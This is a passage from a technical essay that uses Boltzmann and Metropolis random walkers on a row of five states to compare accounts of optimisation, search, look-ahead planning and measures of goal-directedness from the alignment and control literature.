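For a physical walker, the inequality arises because the walker and its surroundings together spread evenly over their joint states. Suppose a molecule exchanges energy with the air around it, and every joint state of the molecule and the air with the same total energy is equally likely. Moving from D to E releases two units of energy into the air, which at β = 1 multiplies the number of states available to the air by exp(2), or about 7.4. The molecule is therefore on E about 7.4 times as often as on D, because that many times more joint states have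 it there.

If we rank only the molecule's states, the good ones are more likely, but the joint states of the molecule and the air are all equally likely. Yudkowsky similarly argues that optimisation in general moves disorder from things we care about into things we don't, such as waste heat, and that someone who cared equally about every detail of the universe could never optimise anything.

Dovetail responds that optimisation can be a temporary property of a system's path. This fits a walker climbing out of C, which gains utility for a few steps before it settles. The idea fits a settled walker less well, because that walker keeps its advantage over an indifferent one for as long as the chain runs.

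### Targets chosen afterwards

We could define any system's target as the state it ends in. A walker that happened to stop on C would then count as a perfect optimiser for being on C.

In *Draft: Detecting optimization*, Altair compares this to seeing a coin land heads 20 times in a row. A fair coin produces every sequence of 20 flips with the same probability, about one in a million, but we rightly suspect this coin of being biased. If one coin in a thousand always landed heads, the odds in favour of such a coin would now be about 1,000 to 1. An irregular sequence doesn't justify the same suspicion. A coin could be built to produce exactly that sequence, but about a million such coins are equally plausible, so the prior probability of any one of them is tiny.

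Altair answers that, in general, a target should have a short description. "All ones" describes one 20-bit string briefly, but most such strings have no description much shorter than themselves. A walker's repeated returns to the all-ones string are therefore good evidence of a target, unlike a single visit to an irregular string.

The answer works less well for small systems. Ortega and Braun showed that any distribution that gives every state a positive probability is a Boltzmann distribution for some choice of utilities. In the row, we can fit any set of long-run shares by choosing five utilities, and there is no simpler rule to test them against. Counting the ones in a string is a short rule that ranks more than a million strings, so the walker's behaviour could easily have contradicted it.

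### An ordering or a utility

Altair argues that an ordering of the states is enough to say that optimisation is taking place. A system optimises when its state moves up the ordering over time, and how much better one state is than another doesn't matter. *Order-theoretic optimization* explains that the ordering must let us compare any two states and must be transitive, so if C is below B and B is below A, then C is below A. The system doesn't need to represent the ordering internally. In Altair's view, utilities are necessary only for agents, which have to choose between gambles. For instance, if someone prefers E to A and A to C, the ordering alone doesn't determine whether they should trade A for a coin flip between E and C.

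*Some Problems with Ordinal Optimization Frame* objects that the same difficulty arises whenever outcomes are random, even if nobody is choosing. It compares a system that is equally likely to reach the best or the third-best state with one that ends up in the second-best or the fourth-best. We can't determine from an ordering of the states which system optimises more. We also need a number for each state, and measuring optimisation then becomes much like measuring expected reward.

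Whether this affects Boltzmann chains depends on whether they have settled. For settled walkers with the same base distribution and utilities, a higher β never lowers the probability of reaching any given level of utility or better, so the ordering alone is enough to rank them. This can fail for walkers that start on A and stop after 100 steps. A walker at β = 3 is then on one of the two best states about 95% of the time, compared with about 80% at β = 1, but it is on E only about 5% of the time, compared with more than half at β = 1. Which walker has done better depends on how much better E is than A.

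Yudkowsky's bits could supply the missing numbers. The walker at β = 1 then scores higher, with about 1.7 bits to 1.3. But this makes E exactly one bit better than A because E's target is half the size, and it is hard to see why anyone's preferences should match the sizes of targets.

The Boltzmann chain also complicates Altair's division between optimisers and agents. At infinite β, the Metropolis rule needs only an ordering of states, but at any finite positive β it also uses the size of the difference in utility. The chain therefore responds to the kind of number that Altair reserves for agents, but it never chooses between gambles. It only compares its current state with another definite state. Responding to amounts of utility is therefore not enough to make a system an agent in Altair's sense.

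### Utility as a code length

Wentworth's account uses the Boltzmann formula in its definition of optimisation. For Wentworth, to optimise a system is to reduce the average number of bits needed to describe its state, using a code suited to some fixed model of how the world should be. An efficient code uses −log₂ P bits for a state with probability P, so states that are more likely under the model get shorter descriptions.

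Any utility function over a finite set of states gives such a model. Wentworth sets the probability of each state x to

exp(αU(x)) / Z,

where α is any positive constant and Z makes the probabilities add up to one. Machine-learning researchers call this formula a softmax, and it is the Boltzmann distribution with a uniform base. The description length of x is then (ln Z − αU(x))/ln 2 bits, which falls in a straight line as utility rises. Raising expected utility and shortening the average description are therefore the same thing.

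It would be easy to conclude that a Boltzmann chain is an ideal optimiser in Wentworth's sense, because it settles on the very distribution that defines the code. In fact it doesn't reach the shortest average description. That length has two parts:

average description length = entropy of p + relative entropy of p to the model,

where p is the system's actual distribution and everything is in bits. The chain reduces only the relative entropy. For the row with α = 1, the figures are as follows.

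| Distribution | Entropy | Relative entropy | Average description length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always on C | 0 | 5.08 | 5.08 |
| Uniform | 2.32 | 0.74 | 3.06 |
| Settled at β = 1 | 1.66 | 0 | 1.66 |
| Always on E | 0 | 0.76 | 0.76 |

A walker at β = 1 that starts on C shortens its average description from 5.08 to 1.66 bits, so it optimises in Wentworth's sense. One that starts on E lengthens its average description from 0.76 to 1.66 bits. Its distribution comes to match the model exactly, but its state also becomes less predictable, which lengthens the description more than the match shortens it.

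Wentworth is mainly interested in cases where the entropy can't change. Then the only way to shorten the description is to make the world look more like the model, which is what the chain does. He shows we can always redescribe a problem so that its entropy is fixed. For example, if the choice is between flipping a coin and rolling a die, we can suppose both always happen, include both results in the state, and let the choice decide only which result counts. This makes the chain's behaviour look more like optimisation, but only because the walker's randomness no longer counts against it.

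Readers of Wentworth's post questioned whether bits measure anything that matters about optimisation. One imagined ten heavy rocks and a wall with ten rows of ten cubby-holes. Filling the top row is as specific a goal as filling the bottom row, but it takes more work. Wentworth replied that energy matters because we could have used it to improve something else, so a full accounting would include the rest of the world. For the walker, that would mean including whatever supplies its randomness and absorbs its heat.

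A more basic difficulty is that these bits change with the units of utility. With α = 1, E's description is 4.3 bits shorter than C's. If we measured utility in hundredths, so that E was worth 300, the difference would be 433 bits. Choosing a different α has the same effect, and Wentworth notes that every α gives a valid model. The bits are utility multiplied by an arbitrary constant, whereas Yudkowsky's bits stay the same however we rescale utility. If we knew the inverse temperature β, we could fix the constant by setting α equal to β, since βU has no units. But the same move from C to E would then count for 4.3 bits at β = 1 and 13.0 bits at β = 3.

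## What does genuine search do that this rule does not?

Most proposed definitions of optimisation depend on where a system ends up, while definitions of search depend on how it gets there. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) reserves the word "optimiser" for a system that internally searches a space of possibilities, such as outputs, plans or strategies, for those that score highly on an objective the system itself represents.

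Hubinger and colleagues want to know whether training can produce a neural network that runs its own search, possibly for something other than what its designers intended. Behaviour alone can't answer that, because even a brick behaves as though it were maximising some objective, such as one that gives 1 for doing exactly what the brick does and 0 for anything else. Their definition of an optimiser also excludes most plants, because a plant carries out responses that evolution selected and doesn't compare alternatives.

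In a footnote, they assume that search is enough to give a system a coherent objective, but add that it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for this. So showing that a Boltzmann chain doesn't search wouldn't settle whether it has a goal.

### Selection and control

Abram Demski's *Selection vs Control* argues that the word "optimiser" covers two things. A selection process can try any element of its search space, gets feedback on each one it tries, and is judged only by its final output. Demski's first example is simulated annealing. A control process gets a single attempt. A heat-seeking missile, for example, follows one path, and each turn it makes affects which turns are possible later. Demski points out that the definition in Hubinger and colleagues' paper covers selection but not control, so it excludes thermostats and plants, some of which achieve complicated things.

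A Boltzmann chain may or may not be genuine search, depending on whether the states it passes through have consequences of their own. Suppose a computer uses the Metropolis rule to find a good route for a delivery van. The bad routes it passes through only use computing time, because the van drives only the final route. A commuter could follow the same rule with the same probabilities, driving one route each day and sometimes switching to a similar one, but would have to drive every bad route to work.

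This contrast between processes where the end result matters and processes where every step matters seems the best of the definitions Demski considers, but natural selection is a counterexample. It is clearly a selection process, yet it looks more like the kind where every step matters. Demski ends up unsure, and suggests that selection and control may be two ways of analysing a system rather than two kinds of system.

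A controller can also contain a search, and vice versa. A chess program is a controller because it can't take back its moves, but it chooses each move by searching through many possible continuations. Conversely, a search has to decide what to evaluate next, and it can't recover the time it spends on a bad choice. Demski therefore says that a search that only tries small changes to its latest candidate has a controller inside it. In simulated annealing, that controller is the Metropolis rule.

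### Is the Metropolis rule already a search?

There is a good case that the Metropolis rule is genuine search, at least on a computer. At each step the program generates a candidate, computes its utility, compares this with the utility of the current state, and then accepts or rejects the move. The utility function is written into the program, so the program represents its objective. Hubinger and colleagues count learning algorithms as optimisers because they search through possible parameters and improve them by some objective. Whitelam and colleagues trained neural networks with the Metropolis rule, which makes it a learning algorithm of this kind. The definition of an optimiser does not require considering more than one candidate at a time.

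Evaluating a state is also separate from moving to it. In the row of five states at β = 1, once the walker has settled, the program computes a neighbour's utility and then rejects the move on about 38% of steps.

A particle in a warm fluid responds to the force at its present position and to random blows from the molecules around it. If it starts up a slope without enough energy to reach the top, it slides back. We could call this a refused proposal, but the particle had to begin the climb, and nothing calculated the energy at the top in advance. The particle can have the same statistics as the program without ever having a candidate state distinct from its own.

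So the program meets the definition and the particle doesn't, as we should expect from a definition based on internal structure. But the program's search is very limited. It evaluates one candidate at a time, stores only the current state, makes no use of patterns in the utilities and doesn't evaluate what a move might lead to. Fuller kinds of search differ in each of these respects.

### Several candidates before a move

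The simplest way to consider several candidates is random shooting, which Honda (2025) describes in *Model Predictive Control via Probabilistic Inference*, a tutorial on controlling robots and vehicles. The controller samples many sequences of future actions, uses a model to predict where each would lead, adds up the predicted penalties for each and picks the sequence with the lowest total. It usually carries out only the first action, then observes the new state and plans again.

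A walker on A could use this method with plans of four moves, each left or right with equal probability. There are 16 such plans, and only the one that goes right every time ends on E. Finding it takes 16 samples on average, or 64 simulated moves, slightly more than the 58 real steps a Metropolis walker needs at β = 1. The search saves no work here, but the failed attempts happen in the model, so the walker itself reaches E in four steps.

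The method soon becomes impractical. If E were 20 moves away, only about one plan in a million would lead straight there. Honda notes that the number of samples needed grows exponentially with the number of quantities the controller must choose.

A more efficient method, model predictive path integral control, also uses Boltzmann weights. It weights each sampled plan by exp(−cost/λ), where λ is a temperature, and uses all the weighted samples to estimate a distribution of good plans instead of keeping only the best one. The controller often acts on the average of this distribution. Because it compares predicted outcomes before it acts, it searches in the full sense. Finding exponential weights in a system is therefore no evidence against search.

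### The search inside the global draw

A program that computes the sum Z directly has to evaluate every state before it can make one global draw, which means 1,048,576 evaluations for strings of 20 bits. This is true even though the global draw seems to involve less searching than the Metropolis rule, because it makes no proposals and never rejects a move.

This is an exhaustive search. Once the program has computed every utility, it could report the best state with almost no further computation. Instead it uses the utilities to make a random draw, which at β = 3 returns a state other than E about 5% of the time. Nearly all the computation happens before that draw, so we overlook it if we count only the draw as the system's behaviour.

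Language models generate text with this kind of draw. At each step, the model scores every word or word fragment in its vocabulary, and a sampling program picks one with probability proportional to the exponential of its score. *FlashSampling* (Ruiz, Qin and colleagues, 2026) mainly tests its method with a vocabulary of 151,936 entries. It cites measurements in which the draw took more than 10% of the time needed to generate each word or fragment. Its faster method makes exactly the same random choice without computing Z.

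### The same odds from a race

The method relies on the Gumbel-max trick. We multiply each state's utility by β, add an independent random number from the Gumbel distribution to each product, and choose the state with the highest total. This chooses each state with exactly its Boltzmann probability. The same is true in McFadden's model of choice, but in this method the system generates the noise itself.

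Huijben, Kool and colleagues (2021), in *A Review of the Gumbel-max Trick and its Extensions for Discrete Stochasticity*, explain the result by imagining a race. Suppose that each state y has an alarm that goes off at a random time, at a rate of w(y) = exp(βU(y)). In a very short time dt, the alarm for y goes off with probability w(y)dt, and some alarm goes off with probability Z dt, where Z is the sum of all the rates. The probability that the first alarm belongs to y is therefore

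w(y) dt / (Z dt) = exp(βU(y)) / Z.

In Huijben and colleagues' example, eight students and two professors arrive at a scientific poster each hour, all at random times. The first person to arrive is a student with probability 0.8.

To get from the race to the noisy utilities, write each waiting time as T(y) = X(y)/w(y), where X(y) is the random waiting time of an alarm with a rate of 1. Taking logarithms gives

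−ln T(y) = βU(y) − ln X(y).

The last term, −ln X(y), is a random number with a Gumbel distribution. The state with the shortest wait therefore has the highest noisy utility, so both methods pick the same state.

A program can go through the states one by one, add noise to each score and keep the highest total so far. Ruiz and colleagues point out that it only needs to store the best noisy score and the state it belongs to. This is a search, because the program evaluates every candidate against a represented objective and selects the one with the highest total. Only the noise distinguishes it from an ordinary search for the best state. If we divide the totals by β, the program is adding noise of size 1/β to the utilities, so a colder system has less noise.

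The race can also happen physically, without a list of candidates or any step that evaluates or compares them. A molecule may have several ways of leaving its current state, each with its own rate, and it leaves by whichever happens first. If the rates are proportional to the Boltzmann weights of the destinations, the molecule follows the neighbour-weighted rule exactly. If it also had a direct route to every state, it would perform the global draw. The physical race has a drawback too, because the system needs a separate route to each state, with all of them available at once.

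An exhaustive search and a set of independent random events can produce the same distribution. Only the first mechanism searches, so the two differ more sharply than Luce's and McFadden's models do.

*A\* Sampling* (2014) describes two odd properties of the winning score. The score follows a Gumbel distribution with an average of ln Z + 0.58, so we could estimate Z by averaging many winning scores, even though the program never adds up the weights. For the row at β = 1, ln Z is 3.52, the same as the free energy of the settled chain. The winning score is also independent of which state wins, so an unusually high score is no evidence that the draw landed on E.

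### Memory and structure

The pass through the noisy scores works because the program stores the best one so far. If we give a Metropolis walker a similar record, the record can only improve, and at any finite β it is certain to show E eventually. The walker and the record together still form a Markov chain, but the chain lacks detailed balance because the record can change from A to E but never back. The chain therefore doesn't settle on a Boltzmann distribution over combinations of walker and record.

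Honda describes another use of memory. When a controller plans again after each action, it can start from the distribution of good plans it found the previous time. Most of that earlier search is still useful because the situation has changed by only one step.

Searches can also use structure in the problem. The Metropolis rule treats utility as a black box that takes a state and returns a number. On strings of 20 bits, even a very cold walker needs 72 steps on average to get from all zeros to all ones. A program that used the fact that each bit contributes separately to utility would flip each bit once and finish in 20 steps. It could also detect that it had finished, whereas the Metropolis rule includes no test for whether the walker has reached the best string.

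Some searches discover structure as they run. Estimation-of-distribution algorithms, which Demski mentions, build a model of where good candidates lie and use it to choose new ones. When each evaluation takes a lot of resources, it can be worth running a second search to decide which candidate to test next.

Structure can also reduce the computation needed for the global draw. If we know that no state in some region has a utility above 1, and we have already found a noisy score too high for anything in that region to beat, we can skip the whole region. Huijben and colleagues explain that A* sampling combines such bounds with a way of generating the noise that needs far fewer random numbers. Its draws are still exact, and it works even with infinitely many states. An exact draw therefore doesn't always require evaluating every state, but a system that skips some states needs other information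 about the utilities.

Memory and structure make a search better, but a process needs little of either to count as a search. A program that tests states at random and reports the best one uses no structure, yet it would still be odd to deny that it searches.

### Looking ahead

The walker on B shows why look-ahead matters. It can reach E only through C, but the neighbour-weighted rule at β = 1 gives C a weight of 1 and A, B's only other neighbour, a weight of 7.39. The walker therefore goes back to A with probability 7.39/8.39, or 0.88. Raising β makes this even more likely.

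*Efficient computation of optimal actions* (Todorov, 2009) begins with the problem that choosing the best immediate action doesn't lead to the best actions overall. Considering every possible future one by one is impractical because their number grows exponentially with time. The usual solution is to compute the long-run value V(x) of each state, which accounts for everything that can be reached from it. A walker can then choose well by comparing only the values of neighbouring states.

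In Todorov's version of the problem, the walker incurs a cost c(x) for each step it spends on state x until it reaches a goal. At each step it can choose any probabilities u(y) for the next state, but it incurs a second cost equal to the relative entropy of u from a base distribution q(y|x), which describes how it would move if left alone. Dvijotham and Todorov (2012) point out in *A Unifying Framework for Linearly Solvable Control* that without this second cost the problem would be trivial, since the walker could jump straight to the lowest-cost state. The second cost is infinite for any move that the base distribution rules out, so a walker on B can't jump to E.

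The best the walker can do from x is the maximum, over all choices of u, of

−c(x) + sum of u(y)V(y) − relative entropy of u from q.

Apart from the constant c(x), this is the trade-off between utility and information that the Boltzmann distribution solves, with long-run value in place of utility and β = 1. We can therefore reuse the solution:

u(y) = q(y|x) exp(V(y)) / G(x), where G(x) is the sum of q(y|x) exp(V(y)) over all states y.

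The optimal moves have the same exponential form as the neighbour-weighted rule, but the exponent contains the long-run value of the next state instead of its immediate utility. We can call this the value-weighted rule.

We still need the values. At the maximum, the last two terms of the trade-off add up to ln G(x), so

V(x) = −c(x) + ln G(x).

Now write z(x) for exp(V(x)) and take the exponential of both sides:

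z(x) = exp(−c(x)) × sum of q(y|x) z(y).

This equation is linear, meaning it only multiplies the unknown values by constants and adds them. Equations for long-run value normally contain a maximum over all actions at every state, which a program has to find by trying the actions. Todorov's formula for the best u removes that step.

For the row, let E be the goal, with z(E) = 1, and let each step on any other state cost 1. The base distribution is the usual random walk, which stays on A when it tries to go left from there. With a = exp(−1)/2, or 0.184, the equations are

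z(A) = a × (z(A) + z(B))

z(B) = a × (z(A) + z(C))

z(C) = a × (z(B) + z(D))

z(D) = a × (z(C) + 1).

Solving them gives the values below. The last two columns give the probability of a step to the right.

| State | Utility | z | Long-run value | Neighbour-weighted, β = 1 | Value-weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0.0016 | −6.5 | 0.27 | 0.82 |
| B | 1 | 0.0070 | −5.0 | 0.12 | 0.96 |
| C | 0 | 0.0363 | −3.3 | 0.50 | 0.96 |
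| D | 1 | 0.1906 | −1.7 | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| E | 3 | 1 | 0 | | |

Under the value-weighted rule, a walker at B moves to C with probability 0.0363/(0.0363 + 0.0016), or 0.96. A walker that starts at A reaches E in 4.5 steps on average, compared with 80 under the neighbour-weighted rule. The long-run value of A is −6.5, the sum of deductions of 4.5 for those steps and 2.0 for departing from the random walk.

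### Is the comparison fair?

The comparison changes more than the amount of look-ahead. The value-weighted walker has E as its goal, and A's utility of 2 has no effect. Perhaps it crosses the valley only because we set E as the goal.

We can check by restoring the original utilities and having the walker maximise the total utility of the next n states it visits, minus the same relative entropy penalty. Todorov's method also covers problems with a fixed number of steps, and for n = 1 it gives exactly the neighbour-weighted rule at β = 1. The table shows how the first move from B changes as n increases.

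| States ahead | Probability of stepping from B to C |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.12 |
| 2 | 0.07 |
| 4 | 0.18 |
| 6 | 0.50 |
| 8 | 0.81 |
| 10 | 0.91 |

With enough look-ahead, the walker crosses the valley even though E is not set as its goal. A little look-ahead makes crossing less likely, because a walker that looks two states ahead also weighs the option of staying on A for a second step. It has to look about six states ahead before the possible time on E makes up for the poor states on the way. The neighbour-weighted rule is therefore the version with the shortest look-ahead in a family of rules, and the other versions plan.

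### A draw over whole paths

Todorov also gives a way to understand z without solving any equations. If a walker starts from x and moves at random according to the base distribution until it reaches the goal, z(x) is the average of exp(−total cost) over all the paths it might take.

From B, a random walker takes 18 steps on average to reach E, but long paths contribute very little to z(B) because their weight falls exponentially with length. The direct path through C and D takes three steps and has a probability of 1/8, so it contributes exp(−3)/8, or 0.0062, which is 89% of z(B).

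The value-weighted walker follows that direct path 89% of the time. In general, it takes each path from x to the goal with probability

base probability of the path × exp(−total cost of the path) / z(x).

This is the global draw again, with paths in place of states and z(x) in place of Z. As before, the hidden work is in computing the normalising sum. The walker can go back and forth any number of times, so there are infinitely many paths from B to E and no program could list them all. The linear equations avoid listing them because what can happen after the walker reaches C doesn't depend on how it got there, so all the paths through C share the same value from that point on.

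### Where the planning happens

We can solve the equations by starting with z = 1 at E and z = 0 everywhere else, then applying the equations repeatedly. D gets a positive value in the first round, C in the second, B in the third and A in the fourth, so each round carries the effect of the goal one state further back. The walker doesn't move during these rounds. Further rounds change the values slightly until they settle on those in the table.

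It is debatable whether this planning is search. Hubinger and colleagues count planning algorithms as optimisers because they search through possible plans and pick good ones. Todorov's method doesn't generate plans and score them, and he presents it as a replacement for exhaustive search over actions. Demski similarly notes that a guided missile may use explicit formulas to work out how to reach its target, in which case it wouldn't count as searching. Yet Todorov's solution takes every path to E into account, as a search through all of them would. If search requires separate candidates, then searching and looking ahead can occur separately, since the Metropolis program only searches and Todorov's method only looks ahead.

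Solving the linear equations can take much less computation than other methods. With a high enough penalty per step, the long-run values give the length of the shortest path from each state to the goal. Todorov tested this on a map of 190,914 internet routers. After rounding down, every length was correct, and the method was about five times faster than a standard one.

But there is one unknown for every state, and if M variables can each take K values, there are K to the power M states. With 25 variables of four values each, that is already more than a million billion unknowns. Matsubara, Gómez and Kappen (2014) ran into this problem with simulated robot arms in *Latent Kullback Leibler Control for Continuous-State Systems using Probabilistic Graphical Models*, and had to use approximations that treat each variable almost separately.

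A walker that already has the long-run values doesn't need to plan. At each step it looks up the values of its two neighbours and chooses between them in proportion to their exponentials, which is the same calculation as the neighbour-weighted rule with different numbers. The long-run values rise steadily from −6.5 at A to 0 at E, so planning has in effect removed the valley. At B, the walker using these values goes on to C 96% of the time, and it does no more work per step than the walker using the neighbour-weighted rule, which goes back to A 88% of the time.

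Guan, Raginsky and Willett (2014) deliberately use this separation in *Online Markov Decision Processes with Kullback–Leibler Control Cost*. They consider a tracker following a target that moves unpredictably, so the costs keep changing. Their strategy divides time into longer and longer phases. At the start of each phase, the tracker computes new move probabilities from the average of the costs in all the earlier phases, then follows them without further planning until the phase ends. This saves computing time, but the tracker falls further behind the best fixed rule than it would if it updated more often.

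The system in *Jump Operator Planning* (Ringstrom, Hasanbeig and Abate, 2020) stores a collection of such rules, one for each goal. When a new task requires reaching several goals in a certain order, the system plans only the sequence, without recomputing how to reach each goal.

Stored values don't have to come from planning in the first place. Todorov gives a learning rule in which the walker wanders at random and adjusts its estimates as it goes. After a step from x to y, it moves its estimate of z(x) a little way towards

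exp(−c(x)) × its current estimate of z(y).

The walker needs no model of the row and never compares plans. It only needs to observe where each step takes it and the penalty for that step, and with enough experience its estimates approach the values the equations give. A walker that steps from B to C 96% of the time might therefore have just worked out a route, be using values a planner computed long ago, or have learned its values by wandering. If the goal moved from E to A, a walker that recomputed its values would turn round, whereas one with stored values would carry on to E.

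## Can an observer tell the two apart from behaviour?

An observer who sees a walker step from B to C 96% of the time can't tell whether it has just planned a route or is looking up stored values. The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that we can predict any system in two ways, which *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) compares. Under the physical stance, we use the laws of physics and our knowledge of how the system is built. Under the intentional stance, we treat the system as a rational agent and work out what it would do, given its beliefs and desires. Newton's laws directly predict that a falling stone follows a parabola, whereas saying that the stone wants to reach the ground leaves the parabola unexplained.

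### Almost anything fits

The worry is that the intentional stance fits anything, even Hubinger and colleagues' brick. *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2024) describes a goal as an imagined environment plus an event that counts as success. A system is optimal for a goal if no other system would be more likely to succeed at least once. Every system is then optimal for some goal, because we can define success so that it happens whatever the system does.

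A stricter test requires a goal that only this system's behaviour achieves best. In *Formalising the intentional stance 2*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) proved that such a goal exists exactly when the system's behaviour is deterministic. For example, the neighbour-weighted walker at β = 1 steps from B to A 88% of the time and to C 12% of the time. If this mixture is optimal for some goal, both steps must be equally good, since otherwise the walker would do better by always taking the better one. But then a walker that always steps to A is optimal too. So no goal singles out a Boltzmann walker at finite β, although one does single out a machine that always gives the same output.

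The result changes if we limit which systems are possible. Suppose a driver has to take the second exit from a motorway but can't remember whether the first has gone by. Always exiting and never exiting both fail, but exiting with probability ½ at each exit succeeds a quarter of the time, which is the best a driver without memory can do. Random behaviour can also be the only optimum if the objective penalises information processing, as in Ortega and Braun's trade-off, whose unique solution is the Boltzmann distribution.

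An observer can attribute beliefs to a system as easily as goals. In *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) call a system a good regulator if, from some set of starting conditions, it and its environment stay within a chosen range forever, such as a thermostat that keeps a room between 19°C and 25°C. They proved that an observer can always interpret a good regulator as having beliefs about its environment and updating them consistently as information arrives. But the observer chooses the range and the interpretation, and the beliefs may be trivial. For example, a heater with no controls is a good regulator if leaving it on happens to keep the room in range. Its only belief is that the room is in range, and that belief never changes. The theorem covers only deterministic systems, and Virgo and colleagues say that extending it to random ones is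 not straightforward.

### Comparing two descriptions

If both stances are always available, we can still ask which better predicts the system's behaviour. To calculate this, Orseau and colleagues call a system a device if we describe it by how it responds to inputs, and an agent if we describe it by the goal it pursues. They give each description a prior probability of ½, then use Bayes' rule to update on the system's behaviour.

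The test case is a triangle moving around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. A device's move depends only on its previous move and the kind of cell in front of it, which makes 24 possible situations. An agent heads for one of the balloons by the shortest route but makes a wrong move with a fixed probability. When the triangle ran in circles for 25 steps, the odds were more than 200 million to one in favour of a device. When it went straight to a balloon, they were about 940 to one in favour of an agent. An agent was also the better description of a triangle that took 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away, because few devices would have reached it at all.

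The answer depends on which hypotheses the observer considers. One path headed for one balloon and then turned towards another. If agents could have only one goal, a device was the better explanation, but if they could occasionally switch goals, an agent was a much better one. A triangle that moved at random for 100 steps was classified as a device with probability 0.92, although uniform guessing would have predicted its moves better than either description.

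This method reveals little in the row of five states, because "it is heading for E and sometimes errs" and "it nearly always steps right" both describe the value-weighted walker well and are equally short. Orseau and colleagues call Dennett's thermostat a borderline case for the same reason. More generally, they point out that if we penalise descriptions only for their length, a device description can include a complete planning program, so it never needs to be more than a fixed amount longer than the agent description. They suggest penalising computing time as well. McGregor and colleagues doubt that agents and non-agents can be told apart in this way even in principle.

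### Boltzmann choices as a yardstick

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, replace the choice between two categories with a score, maximum entropy goal-directedness. We calculate it in four steps:

1. Choose a utility function that the system might be pursuing.
2. For each average utility that is achievable, find the most random way of choosing that achieves it.
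3. From these, take the one that best predicts the system's actual choices.
4. Subtract the accuracy of a uniform guess.

Accuracy here means the average logarithm of the probability given to the system's choice. For several decisions in a row, we add up the results.

The second step allows for every level of competence, so a system can score above zero without being good at pursuing the utility. For each level, it uses the most random choices that obtain that much utility on average, because anything less random would assume something more about the system. For a single decision, the most random distribution with a given average utility is the Boltzmann distribution. The candidates are therefore Boltzmann choices at every possible β, and the third step amounts to fitting β.

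In MacDermott and colleagues' main example, a mouse sees a piece of cheese to its left or right and moves towards it with probability 0.8. Let the utility be +1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it. The best β makes the Boltzmann probability of moving towards the cheese equal to 0.8:

exp(β) / (exp(β) + exp(−β)) = 0.8, so exp(2β) = 4 and β = ln 2 ≈ 0.69.

Accuracy of this model: 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 = −0.50.

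Accuracy of a uniform guess: ln 0.5 = −0.69.

Score: −0.50 − (−0.69) = 0.19.

The unit is the nat, which is about 1.44 bits. A mouse that always went to the cheese would be best described by an infinite β and would score 0.69 nats, the maximum for one choice between two options. (This equals the first mouse's β only by coincidence.)

β is hard to interpret because it depends on the units of utility, but the score does not depend on them when β is fitted. If getting the cheese were worth +2 and missing it −2, the best β would be half as large and the score would still be 0.19. With β fixed at 1, the mouse that always gets the cheese would score 0.57 on the original scale and 0.67 on the doubled one, so it would seem more goal-directed only because we had changed the units.

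The fitted β can be negative. A mouse that moves away from the cheese with probability 0.8 has a best β of −ln 2 and also scores 0.19. MacDermott and colleagues accept this because the score measures how unlikely the system's performance is to be an accident, and consistent failure is as unlikely by chance as consistent success. They mention that we could make the score negative for systems that do worse than chance. A system that can't affect the utility always scores zero.

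### What a Boltzmann chooser scores

A system that makes a single Boltzmann choice matches one of the candidate models exactly, so its score is its relative entropy from the uniform distribution. This is positive whenever β is not zero and the utilities differ. For one global draw from the row, the score is 0.46 nats at β = 1 and 0.35 nats at β = −1, out of a possible 1.61 nats.

The score depends only on the choice probabilities and the utility function. A program that evaluates all five states gets 0.46, and so does a molecule that leaves by whichever of five routes opens first. A positive score is evidence that utility affects the choices, but not that anything evaluated the options.

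If we don't know the utility function, MacDermott and colleagues suggest using the one in some class that gives the highest score. But a loaded die that lands on six half the time, and on each other number a tenth of the time, scores 0.29 nats, more than the mouse, if we may assign any utilities to its faces. They warn that if the utility can depend on a system's own actions, every deterministic system gets the maximum score. They suggest instead choosing utilities over something the actions affect, such as whether the mouse has the cheese.

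They also tested optimal policies in a small grid with a cliff. With a single goal square, the policy scored 37.8 nats for the reward it was optimising. With a goal region of three squares, it scored only 16.8, because more ways of moving do well when the goal is easy, which makes success weaker evidence of optimisation. When they searched for the best-fitting utility instead of using that reward, the score stayed between 32 and 36, because the policy always headed for the nearest goal squares and a narrower goal described its behaviour better.

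### Short sight lowers the score

When a system makes several decisions in a row, the most random way to achieve a given average utility is to weight each move by its long-run value, as in the value-weighted rule. A system that ignores the later effects of its moves can therefore score poorly when measured against this standard.

Suppose a walker starts on B, makes ten moves left or right, and collects the utility of each state it reaches. Each candidate model gives every ten-move path a probability proportional to exp(β × total utility). The score is then the highest value, over all β, of

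β × (the walker's average total) − ln(average of exp(β × total) over random walks).

So in the row, the score depends on the walker's behaviour only through the total utility it collects on average.

| Walker | Average total | Best β | Score (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random walk | 12.9 | 0 | 0 |
| Neighbour-weighted, β = 1 | 17.9 | 0.37 | 0.91 |
| Planner for all ten moves, β = 1 | 23.2 | 1 | 4.17 |
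| Best possible | 25 | infinite | 6.93 |

The neighbour-weighted walker and the planner use the same exponential and β, but the planner scores more than four times as much. If the yardstick covered only one state ahead, the neighbour-weighted walker would match it exactly and score 1.85.

A walker that looks only one step ahead can have a score per step close to zero even if it never takes a step that lowers its utility. If A were worth 1.2 instead of 2, it would still be a local peak, and an infinitely cold neighbour-weighted walker that started there would never leave. It would collect 1.2 per step, slightly less than a random walk's long-run average of 1.24. Over a long run, the walker's score per step would therefore be close to zero, and its best β would be slightly negative. A low score means that this utility, pursued over this period, predicts the behaviour badly, but utility can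 still influence each move.

MacDermott and colleagues also warn that the score covers only situations where we have observed the system. Two nearly identical policies can get very different scores if a different first move leads them to different parts of the state space.

### Changing the consequences

Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) propose in *Discovering Agents* that agents are systems that would adapt their behaviour if their actions influenced the world differently. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is very good at stopping water, but it would not change if the pipe were wider. Kenton and colleagues use this example against methods like that of Orseau and colleagues, which consider only what a system actually does.

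In their example, a mouse stands on ice between two squares. When it aims for one square, it slips to the other a quarter of the time. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9, so aiming right gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1, or 0.7. If the ice changed so that the mouse slipped three-quarters of the time, aiming right would succeed with probability 0.3, and a mouse that knew about the change would aim left.

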